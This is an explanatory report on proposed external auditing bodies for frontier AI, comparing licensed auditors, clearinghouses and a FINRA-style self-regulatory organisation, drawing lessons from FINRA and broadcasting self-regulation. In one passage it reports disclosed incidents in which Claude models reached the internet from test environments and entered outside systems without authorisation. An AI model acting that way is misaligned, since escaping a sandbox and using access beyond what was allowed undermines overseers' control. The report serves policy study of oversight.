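# External Auditing Bodies for Frontier AI: Independent Funding, Government Accreditation and the FINRA Model

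## What an external auditing body would do, and who has proposed one

An external auditing body for AI is an organisation that checks the safety claims of companies that build AI models and is separate from those companies. The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. During 2026, company executives, members of Congress, state legislators, researchers and the White House each proposed a version. In most versions industry pays, but the proposals differ on who chooses the auditor, whether government has any say, and what happens when an auditor finds something wrong.

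Many of the proposals borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by US brokerage firms. It writes and enforces rules for those firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Other proposals borrow from company accounting, where private firms audit the books and a separate board oversees the auditors.

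### Testing, auditing, accrediting and licensing

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and the developer's own staff can run one. For example, if a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, testers might ask the model how to grow and spread a pathogen, with its safeguards on and then off, and have biologists grade the answers.

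The claim could still be false, because the developer might have tested an earlier version of the model, asked only easy questions, or left a bad result out of the published report. An auditor looks for these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. In the bioweapon case, the auditor would want the full test results, the version of the model that was tested, the training records and time alone with the staff. The auditor would probably also rerun some of the tests, so an audit usually includes evaluations.

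Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

Someone then has to vouch for the auditor. Fortune ran an opinion piece by Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Accreditation is a formal finding by a recognised authority that an auditor is competent and impartial. Here that would mean the auditor employs people who understand both microbiology and machine learning, and has no stake in the model's sales. Under A. 11636, a bill in the New York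 State Legislature, a state office would accredit outside verifiers and could withdraw their accreditation. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at a frontier developer for a period after they leave the verifier.

A licence is legal permission to carry out audits. An auditor without accreditation may be unpersuasive, but where the law requires a licence, an unlicensed auditor's report satisfies no legal duty. One office may handle both accreditation and licensing, and several US bills use a single name, independent verification organisation (IVO), for a private auditor that government licenses or recognises. Either way, the permission applies to the auditor and does not authorise the developer to release anything. This distinction matters in Washington because the Trump administration does not want a licensing regime for AI. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) notes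 that the administration has said so repeatedly.

### Why developers' own checks are not enough

Frontier AI companies currently decide whether their own models are safe while competing to sell them. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies run clinical trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration established. The forum post *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, which proposes supervised self-regulation for AI, also discusses competition. Its main example is Anthropic, which had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new model releases.

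Brundage and colleagues find two weaknesses in self-assessment. First, even well-intentioned developers cannot fully foresee how outsiders will use their systems or be harmed by them, and close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. Second, safety staff face pressure to narrow the scope of a test, or to sign off early, so that a launch can go ahead. The market adds to this pressure because a careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but without outside checks both can advertise the same level of safety.

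The evidence that outside testers find safety problems is fairly good, though there is little of it. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by two government units, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found safety problems that developers then fixed. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if audits became routine. This is a reason to scrutinise the paper's estimate of the benefits, but it does not weaken the examples.

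The outside testers, however, had access because developers granted it. Developers typically share non-public material with an evaluator under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be lenient on the first. Testing the public product would miss some models that run only inside the company, as well as details of biological and chemical threats that developers withhold because attackers could use them. In the running example, nobody would want the developer to publish the full transcript of its bioweapon tests, so someone trustworthy has to read it in private.

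*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Outsiders cannot tell what share of such incidents the companies noticed or reported, so these disclosures do not establish that self-reporting works.

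The usual argument against giving the job to a government agency is that agencies pay too little and move too slowly. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the benchmark salary for a strong AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much. He also thinks industry can write technical rules faster than an agency can. The government's record in 2026 gives him some support. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a newly released model, Fable 5, then lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. Kahn reported in July that CAISI, the obvious body to run federal testing, had lost its director after about three months.

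This argument is weaker than the one about conflicts of interest because it relies on Congress's past behavior, which could change. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency higher pay scales, industry funding and quicker procedures. But he says it never has, whereas it has repeatedly combined those features in private bodies under government supervision.

An honest outside auditor could still certify an unsafe model if, for example, its test for bioweapon risk was poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most.

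### Four arrangements under one word

People who call for "auditors" may have quite different institutions in mind.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, with no outside approval. Six companies promised this in an accord with the White House in September 2026.

Government would license or accredit private auditors, which would still compete for developers' business. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the model's appeal is that different parties build the system, test it and set the standard. Fathom campaigns for this model and backed an early version, California's SB 813. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that under the bill, companies would opt into certification and receive some protection from liability in return. Other versions of the model make the audits compulsory.

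A clearinghouse collects fees from developers into a common pool, assigns an auditor to each developer, and pays the auditors from the pool. The auditor of the bioweapon claim would then not depend on the company that made the claim for that job or the next one. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and a clearinghouse would be one such model.

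The FINRA model goes further, with a single self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government supervisor. The SRO's own staff would test AI models, so nobody would need to choose a separate audit firm. Thomas lists the essential features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the SRO does. Congress has used SROs for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. AI already has a voluntary industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. When Lawfare published a proposal to build an SRO for AI, every major US developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Forum. The Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

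| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who approves | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor the developer hires | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company, unless a contract or another law applies |
| Licensed or accredited private auditors | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | A government office, or an accreditor it recognises | The office can remove the auditor; penalties for the developer depend on the statute |
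| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through a common pool | The clearinghouse, or an agency above it | The clearinghouse can stop assigning work to an auditor; it needs legal backing to reach a developer |
| Single SRO | Nobody; SRO staff do the testing | Industry, through compulsory charges | The supervisor approves the SRO's rules and budget | The SRO, with the supervisor above it |

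The arrangements in the table can be combined. For instance, a clearinghouse could assign only licensed auditors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style body in July. In response, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also asked for independent auditing to check whether companies had met the body's standards.

### The proposals of 2026 in order

- April: Mark Thomas proposed a federally supervised SRO for frontier AI.
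- 5 May: The US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).
- Early June: President Trump signed an executive order that moved towards oversight of the most powerful models on national-security grounds, as IAPP's *A view from DC* recounts. The Illinois legislature had by then passed SB 315, which requires third-party audits.
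- 4 June: Members of the House released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with a licence requirement for IVOs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026).
- June: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure.
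- 17 June: The sponsors of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, agreed to align their standards for outside assessment, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).
- 14 July: Hassabis published his plan for an industry-funded standards body, a date given by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.
- 17 July: Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.
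- 22 July: House drafters dated the text of the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), under which government would license private auditors.
- 3 August: The White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, with a 30-day government preview, but did not publish it, as The Next Web reported.
- 29 September: Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to external auditors.
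- 4 October: Trump announced the task force that now oversees the accord, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).
- 3 December: The task force and the six companies set 31 December 2026 as the date by which each company will hire an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Very little of this is law. California and New York have enacted frontier-model laws, but neither requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Illinois measure does require them, and in June DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon. A Virginia statute, the General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, requires only a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether the state should develop a framework for IVOs and license them.

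The FRONTIER Act, New York's A. 11636 and the two California measures are bills, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft. The federal testing framework, the accord and the accord's December deadlines are all voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The plans from Thomas, Google and Hassabis are published proposals with no official standing.

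The Treasury plan is known only from press reports. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and in July it was still unclear which tests the administration wanted or how it would fund the body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

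## How FINRA works and how well it has worked

FINRA, a not-for-profit corporation, oversees almost every stockbroker in the United States. At the end of 2025 it had about 3,700 staff and was responsible for some 3,200 firms and 630,000 individual brokers, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *Maloney Act* (1938) let brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations to regulate themselves. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was formed under that law.

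U.S. law still classifies FINRA as an association of brokers. The SEC may register such an association only after finding that it can enforce securities law against its own members. The association's rules must give members fair representation in choosing directors, charge reasonable fees and divide them equitably among members, provide a fair procedure for discipline, and admit any registered broker who is not disqualified. To keep the association from becoming a cartel, Congress also barred it from fixing commissions or minimum profits.

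The SEC registers FINRA, which admits member firms and examines them with its own employees. FINRA does not accredit independent auditors, though people who ask for a "FINRA for AI" sometimes have that in mind. It gave more than 322,000 qualification exams in 2025, but these were for brokers and other market professionals. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) sketches an AI version in which accredited evaluators test models. That would be an addition to FINRA's design, and a closer precedent for it is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors.

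### From a new rule to a federal court

Every firm that trades securities for the public must be a FINRA member because no other association covers the industry, according to *SEC Could Take Further Actions to Help Achieve Its FINRA Oversight Goals* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Expulsion therefore puts a firm out of that business. Congress did not generally require membership until 1983, as Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

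To limit how brokers sell a risky new product to retired people, for example, FINRA must file a proposed rule with the SEC under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. The SEC then publishes the proposal and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication, it must approve the rule or open formal proceedings on whether to reject it, though it can extend that deadline by up to 45 days. Formal proceedings can bring the total to 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC must approve any rule it finds consistent with the securities laws, so it cannot reject one merely because it would prefer a different rule.

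FINRA's interpretations of existing rules, changes to its internal administration and changes to its fees take effect as soon as it files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. FINRA can therefore start charging its members more without waiting for the SEC to approve the increase. The SEC can also add to, delete or rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, after giving notice and hearing objections.

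Once the rule on risky products is in force, examiners check whether firms obey it. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 risk-based examinations of member firms, about three for every ten members, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for a specific cause. It also assessed about 15,000 investor complaints and processed an average of 885 billion market events a day to look for manipulation and other misconduct.

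If an examiner finds that a firm has broken a rule, FINRA's enforcement staff can settle with the firm or bring a case before a hearing panel, which in some cases can include people from other member firms. A firm that loses can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body with members from inside and outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. An appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend the penalty, except when the penalty is expulsion, the harshest one. FINRA added this exception after a federal appeals court blocked an expedited expulsion in 2024, in a constitutional challenge by Alpine Securities.

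The appeals process is better at correcting harsh penalties than lenient ones. A firm that gets a light penalty has no reason to appeal, and the U.S. Code lets the SEC reduce or cancel a penalty on review but not increase it. The SEC can also bring its own case against the firm, or act against FINRA for failing, without reasonable excuse, to enforce the rules. It may censure FINRA, restrict its activities, remove its directors and officers, or suspend or revoke its registration. Revocation is hard to imagine, since no other association could take on regulating FINRA's 3,200 firms.

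### Who pays and who governs

FINRA gets most of its money from fees that it charges member firms under a formula based on gross revenue, trading volume and number of brokers. A firm cannot lower its bill by choosing a more lenient examiner. The figures below come from FINRA and include its subsidiaries.

| Source of income, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees, after $150 million in rebates to members | $990.9 million | 50% |
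| User fees, such as registration, exams and advertising review | $386.5 million | 20% |
| Contract work, mainly for exchanges and a shared trading database | $285.6 million | 15% |
| Investment returns | $222.2 million | 11% |
| Fines | $77.6 million | 4% |
| Other | $5.6 million | Under 1% |

The investment returns come from a reserve of about $2.3 billion, which FINRA built mainly by selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock market between 2000 and 2006. An AI body would start without such a reserve. FINRA (2026) has budgeted $1,224 million in operating expenses for 2026, about 10% less than in its 2025 budget, and expects $1,623 million in operating revenue.

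FINRA gave its members the $150 million in rebates while its staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700, largely through voluntary buyouts. This looks bad for a regulator funded by its members. But the rebates may have been made because FINRA aims to break even over time and heavy trading had brought in more money than it planned for. The accounts don't show whether the smaller staff catches less misconduct.

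Fines need separate handling, because a regulator that lives on them has a reason to impose too many. FINRA's budget assumes that it will collect none, and it does not tie anyone's pay to them. Its board may spend fine money only on a few purposes, such as new technology, training and investor education. These rules weaken the incentive without removing it. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, the organisation had $84.9 million of spending that qualified in 2025, covered $74.2 million of it with fines, and found the remaining $10.7 million in reserves and surplus. A dollar of fines thus spared it a dollar of its own money. (The accounts give the higher figure of $77.6 million because they also count profits that wrongdoers had to hand over.)

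FINRA's board has 23 seats: 12 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. The by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors (FINRA, *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*). The statute requires only that one or more directors represent investors and the companies that issue securities. An AI bill that copied the statute but not the by-laws would therefore not require a public majority.

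The public majority is also less independent than it sounds. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a brokerage or an SRO, but may have worked in the industry before. The 12 public governors in June 2026 included a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former heads of the SEC division that reviews FINRA's rules. The chair was an industry governor. The SEC appoints none of the governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints all the other governors, including every public one, from its nominating committee's candidates.

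### How the SEC's control grew

FINRA's current relationship with the SEC took decades to develop. In 1934 Congress largely left the stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in if needed. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". In 1938 the Maloney Act applied the same idea to brokers outside the exchanges.

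Congress amended the law in 1975 to address gaps in this arrangement. According to Frazier, the amendments subjected more SRO rules and disciplinary decisions to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to change those rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. The SEC also put informal pressure on SROs. Membership became compulsory in 1983. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of the mid-1990s, Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their own margins wide. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that the SEC then required more varied boards with seats for the public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the GAO to review every three years how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

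Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from this history that a private body that can shut a company out of its market will attract demands for federal control, and that the added approvals and appeals will eliminate the speed that justified making the body private. The history supports his first claim better than his second. Federal control did tighten, often after a failure. But according to Thomas, a full revision of a FINRA rule still often takes only a few months, and small changes take effect immediately. Thomas would let updates to AI test benchmarks take effect immediately too.

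Proposals to copy FINRA should specify whether they mean the 1930s version or today's. Congress found the 1930s version, in which the government stayed mostly in the background, inadequate. Today's version depends on a large, experienced agency that reviews every rule and can enforce the law without FINRA's help. No federal agency yet has that role for frontier AI.

### Madoff, Stanford and the examinations that missed them

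Bernard Madoff's $65 billion Ponzi scheme, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money, is the best-known fraud that FINRA failed to detect. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* states that FINRA or its predecessor had examined Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for two decades, and had added a yearly examination of its trading from 1997. The regular examinations tended to focus on matters such as the firm's finances, supervision, money-laundering controls and emergency plans.

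FINRA also missed a $7.2 billion fraud by R. Allen Stanford. In April 2009 its board set up a committee to find out why. The committee reviewed FINRA's examinations of firms connected with Stanford and Bernard Madoff (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009, *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*). According to InvestmentNews' *Finra's flaws exposed*, it wanted FINRA to rebuild its examinations around detecting fraud. It also told FINRA to end its "near-total reliance" on data from member firms, according to Investment Executive.

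FINRA regulates brokerage and had no authority over the investment-advice side of firms that did both. Financial Advisor's *Finra oversight could cost investors* reports that the committee gave this as one reason FINRA may have missed Madoff's scheme. The limit still matters because many brokers do both kinds of work. FINRA (2026) counts 331,802 brokers, more than half of the total, who are also registered as investment advisers. But limited jurisdiction does not excuse FINRA's reliance on members' own data, because FINRA chose how to examine the firms it did have authority over.

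Industry funding may not fully explain these failures, because the SEC, a government agency, missed Madoff too. Its inspector general found that the agency had conducted five probes, received credible complaints going back to 1992 and caught Madoff in lies, yet never took the basic steps that would have exposed him, according to Reuters' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009). SEC OIG's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that anyone who worked on the examinations had a financial or other improper connection with Madoff that influenced the work.

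The Madoff case suggests that examiners of any kind fail when they accept what the firm tells them. An AI auditor who reads only the developer's own test results runs much the same risk. The case is poor evidence that industry funding causes failure.

### What FINRA catches, and what critics say it lets go

In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry and suspended another 235. It expelled one firm, suspended four and ordered $17.1 million in restitution to investors. It also sent 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. These referrals may matter more than its fines, because FINRA itself cannot send anyone to prison.

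FINRA has been bringing fewer cases. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports that the law firm also counted ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, down from 15. The decline in cases could mean that firms are fixing problems earlier, since FINRA has been encouraging them to fix some informally before they become cases. It could also mean that FINRA's policing has weakened. It is impossible to tell which from the number of punishments without some estimate of how much misconduct goes unpunished.

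Kahn collects several complaints that FINRA is too lenient with the firms it regulates. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that pay its bills over the investors it should protect, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, whose view deserves more weight than most because he used to run FINRA's enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar penalty now and then than to comply.

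The evidence on repeat offenders is thin but supports the same conclusion. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it applied the label to no firms in the first year. Using public records of client complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms, SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG used its own criteria, and it has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises securities litigators. Even so, the gap between 13 and zero is hard to explain by a difference in criteria, and it suggests that FINRA is slow to use an unpleasant power against its own members.

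Outsiders cannot easily check how well the SEC supervises FINRA, because much of the supervision happens in private. The GAO examined 69 SEC reviews of FINRA from fiscal years 2018 to 2020 and found that they often identified deficiencies and that FINRA typically proposed corrections. The public version of the GAO's report omits the number and types of deficiencies because the SEC considers this information confidential. The GAO also found that the SEC measured its oversight by tasks completed, such as meetings held and plans written, which did not show whether FINRA was improving.

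The SEC changed its measures in 2022. It now grades each finding by significance and tracks whether FINRA agrees to fix the serious ones and does so on time. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) reports that the SEC began 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023 and met two of its three new goals. The SEC could not assess the third, on timely fixes, because no finding in fiscal year 2023 was significant enough to count. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether this reflects well on FINRA or the SEC set the threshold too high, because the SEC again withheld the findings.

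The SEC has one useful check on FINRA's work, though it operates out of public view. When SEC staff examine a brokerage and find a problem that FINRA's examiners may have missed, they can refer the case to a specialist SEC unit, which then reviews FINRA's examination. FINRA therefore knows that the SEC may recheck its work. An AI supervisor could similarly retest a sample of the models that the private body had passed.

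The main defence of FINRA is that the SEC could not do the work itself. Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC has repeatedly concluded that the advantages of SROs in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh the risks of capture and of protecting incumbents. The budget comparison slightly overstates FINRA's regulatory work, because its 2026 plan includes $808 million for regulatory operations, and much of the rest goes to market services, arbitration of customers' disputes and other programmes. Still, if Congress abolished FINRA, it would have to give the SEC thousands more staff and hundreds of millions of dollars more a year.

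Like Thomas' argument about government pay, this defence depends on choices that Congress could change, and the SEC has an obvious interest in an arrangement that spares it the work. But it does show that the realistic alternative to FINRA may be fewer examinations, a serious concern for anyone designing an AI body under the same Congress.

### Which of FINRA's conditions hold for frontier AI

Several of the conditions that make FINRA workable also hold for AI. The rules are technical and need frequent revision, and companies know things about their products that officials do not. Rival firms need a lawful way to agree on common standards, and the statute behind FINRA lets it coordinate competitors without exposing them to antitrust liability. The industry can also afford the fees.

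The small number of frontier developers is also usually counted in the model's favour. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members and argues that supervisors could watch them far more closely, whereas a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. He is probably right that a supervisor can follow a dozen companies in more depth than 3,200. But Madoff is a bad example, because examiners visited him for 20 years. They missed his fraud because of what they did not check, and AI examiners could likewise miss a stronger model in internal use if they checked only the one on the market.

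FINRA also relies on having many members. It can expel a brokerage with little effect on the market, but expelling one of a dozen frontier developers would be a national event, so the threat of expulsion is less believable. Each developer would also matter more to the body's budget and politics. Hoefer, who supports a FINRA for AI in the Washington Examiner, accepts that having only a handful of members makes capture a pressing problem, and would not let them decide which companies the rules cover.

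FINRA also works with fairly settled ideas of misconduct. Stealing from a client, rigging a price and lying about a product were considered wrong long before FINRA existed. Victims often notice their money is missing and complain, and FINRA can calculate restitution from their losses. There is no comparable agreement on what counts as unsafe AI, and a model that could help someone build a weapon has no victims to complain until somebody uses it.

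The greatest difference is in how far the harm can be undone. A cheated investor can often get money back, though recovery can go badly, as it did for Madoff's victims. A regulator that acts late can still do some good. Thomas points out that the worst harms from AI may be irreversible and impossible to compensate, so the checks have to come before release. FINRA has little experience with checks of this kind. It screens people and firms before they enter the business and reviews some advertisements and fundraising documents, but its examiners mostly look at what a firm has already done.

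## What self-regulation in broadcasting shows

FINRA works under a powerful agency, and the law in effect requires every brokerage to join FINRA. Broadcasters in the United States and Britain have tried self-regulation with much less support. One of their schemes collapsed after an antitrust suit, one lost its role to the regulator that had appointed it, and two still operate.

| Body | Who paid | Who approved it | Sanction | Outcome |
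|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' Television Code | The broadcasters' trade association | Nobody in government | Loss of a seal | Abandoned in 1983 |
| US Media Rating Council | Media companies and advertisers, through dues; ratings companies cover the cost of their own audits | Nobody in government, though Congress encouraged it | Loss of accreditation | Still operating |
| UK Advertising Standards Authority (broadcast work) | Advertisers, through a 0.1% levy | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Withdrawal of the advert; Ofcom can fine a broadcaster or revoke its licence | Still operating |
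| UK Authority for Television On Demand | On-demand video services, through fees | Ofcom | Orders to comply; Ofcom could fine or suspend a service | Ofcom took the work back in 2016 |

Scholars mostly judge such schemes unfavourably. *Self-Regulation and the Media* (Campbell, 1999) reviewed cases from broadcasting, films, comic books, video games and other media, and concluded that self-regulation rarely lives up to the claims made for it, though it has sometimes usefully supplemented government regulation. Campbell thinks five factors may explain why it works better in some cases than in others: the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards, public participation and the structure of the industry. The review predates both British arrangements, but the factors fit them well.

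### The broadcasters' code

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the trade association of US stations, introduced its Television Code in 1952. The code covered both programmes and advertising. For example, it limited network affiliates to nine and a half minutes of commercials per hour in prime time. Any station could subscribe, and subscribers could display the NAB's seal of good practice. In 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing, according to the federal court's opinion in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982), a case against the code.

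The NAB's Code Authority enforced the rules cheaply, on a budget of about $770,000 a year. It checked each station's programme logs for one or two five-day periods annually. If a station broke the rules persistently or grossly, the NAB's television directors could suspend it after a hearing. A suspended station lost the seal but faced no other penalty.

NAB officials thought this penalty worked, although it seems weak. One testified that the mere power to drop a station had an "inhibiting value", because stations did not want a reputation for defying the system. A 1965 NAB survey found that some advertisers preferred stations that subscribed to the code. The NAB also told the Federal Trade Commission that national advertisers had to comply with the code to get their commercials onto the networks.

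The government also helped, though it never approved the code as a whole. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, twice declined to write its own rules because it considered the code effective enough. In several licence renewals, it noted with favour that the station had kept to the code's advertising limits. Apart from the seal, then, a station had reason to comply because the FCC might write stricter rules if the code failed and would eventually review the station's licence.

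Such pressure is risky because officials can use a private body to get what they could not easily order themselves. *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (Ferguson, 1976) concerned a rule reserving early-evening television for family viewing. It found that the networks, the FCC and the NAB had agreed to let the NAB's review board act as a national board of censors. An appeals court reversed the decision on other grounds, so it has little legal weight. The risk still applies to any private AI body whose members expect the government to treat them worse if they disagree with it.

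### How antitrust law ended the code

The Justice Department sued the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) in June 1979 over three sets of advertising rules. One set limited the minutes of commercials per hour. Another limited the number of interruptions and consecutive commercials. The third barred a station from advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds.

Under the third rule, a company advertising both shampoo and floor polish had to buy a full minute, even if 30 seconds would have been enough. On a popular network programme, the extra time could cost more than $100,000. A large company could afford this, but a small one with a single successful product could not use a few seconds of its commercial to launch another product. Greene ruled in March 1982 that this rule was illegal on its face. He sent the other two sets of rules to trial because it was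 unclear whether the code or the natural limits of broadcasting kept advertising time scarce.

The NAB's defences are the part of the case most relevant to AI because the developers who signed the White House accord might raise similar ones. The NAB argued that the code was voluntary. Greene replied that agreements to restrain trade are almost always voluntary, in the sense that no court would enforce them, and that this one also had monitoring and penalties. The NAB also argued that the code protected the public from too much advertising. Greene held that this was irrelevant even if true. He relied on a Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to poor workmanship. Under that decision, a belief that competition is dangerous does not entitle a private group to replace competition with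 its own regulation.

Finally, the NAB cited praise from the government. Two congressional committees had supported self-regulation in general terms, the Justice Department had written a letter in the 1960s, and the FCC had said the code's limits on advertising in children's programmes were comparable to rules it would have considered writing itself. Greene left open whether the FCC's comments might matter at trial, but held that none of this gave the NAB immunity, which only Congress can grant.

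The NAB also seems to have had mixed motives. It wrote in its manual on self-regulation that the code "directly backstops sales departments' revenue producing", and its staff noted in a memorandum that a longer commercial break offered some broadcasters better revenue.

The parties settled before the trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) took effect in November without any admission by the NAB. It barred the association from making rules on the quantity, length or placement of television advertising, though each station could still set its own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) notes that the code covered many other matters that the settlement would not affect. The NAB nevertheless abandoned the entire code early in 1983, including its rules on programmes. The lawsuit may be only part of the explanation,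 since a code that could no longer limit advertising was less useful to the stations that supported it.

The NAB restricted the supply of the product its members sold. An agreement among AI developers to delay new models would resemble that much more closely than shared tests for bioweapon risk would.

### How the Media Rating Council audits

Advertisers pay for television and radio time according to audience size, so a great deal of money depends on the companies that count viewers and listeners. In 1963 and 1964 a House subcommittee held hearings on whether the counts were accurate. In its 1966 report, the subcommittee advised against a law because statutory regulation would burden the government and probably achieve no more than effective regulation by the industry. By then the industry had set up the organisation now called the Media Rating Council (MRC), whose chief executive described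 its workings to Congress (Ivie, 2009, *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie*).

The MRC uses the word "accreditation" differently from the AI bills. It accredits the audited company, whereas New York's A. 11636 would accredit the auditor.

Members of the MRC pay annual dues, which in 2009 were $12,500, or half that for organisations with revenue under $10 million. The roughly 115 members included television networks, radio groups, advertisers and advertising agencies. Ratings companies such as Nielsen cannot join. They pay only the direct cost of their own audits, and the money goes to the MRC, which hires the accounting firm. This is close to the clearinghouse that some people want for AI, because the audited company pays for the audit without being the auditor's client. The cost can still be a barrier. PPC Land's *Media Rating Council* puts it at hundreds of thousands of dollars for large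 operations and reports complaints that this expense favours established companies.

The dues come from people who rely on the ratings but have opposing interests. Networks gain if Nielsen counts too many viewers, and advertisers gain if it counts too few, so an error in either direction will anger some voting members. FINRA lacks this check because its members are all brokerage firms, and the investors who use them are not members.

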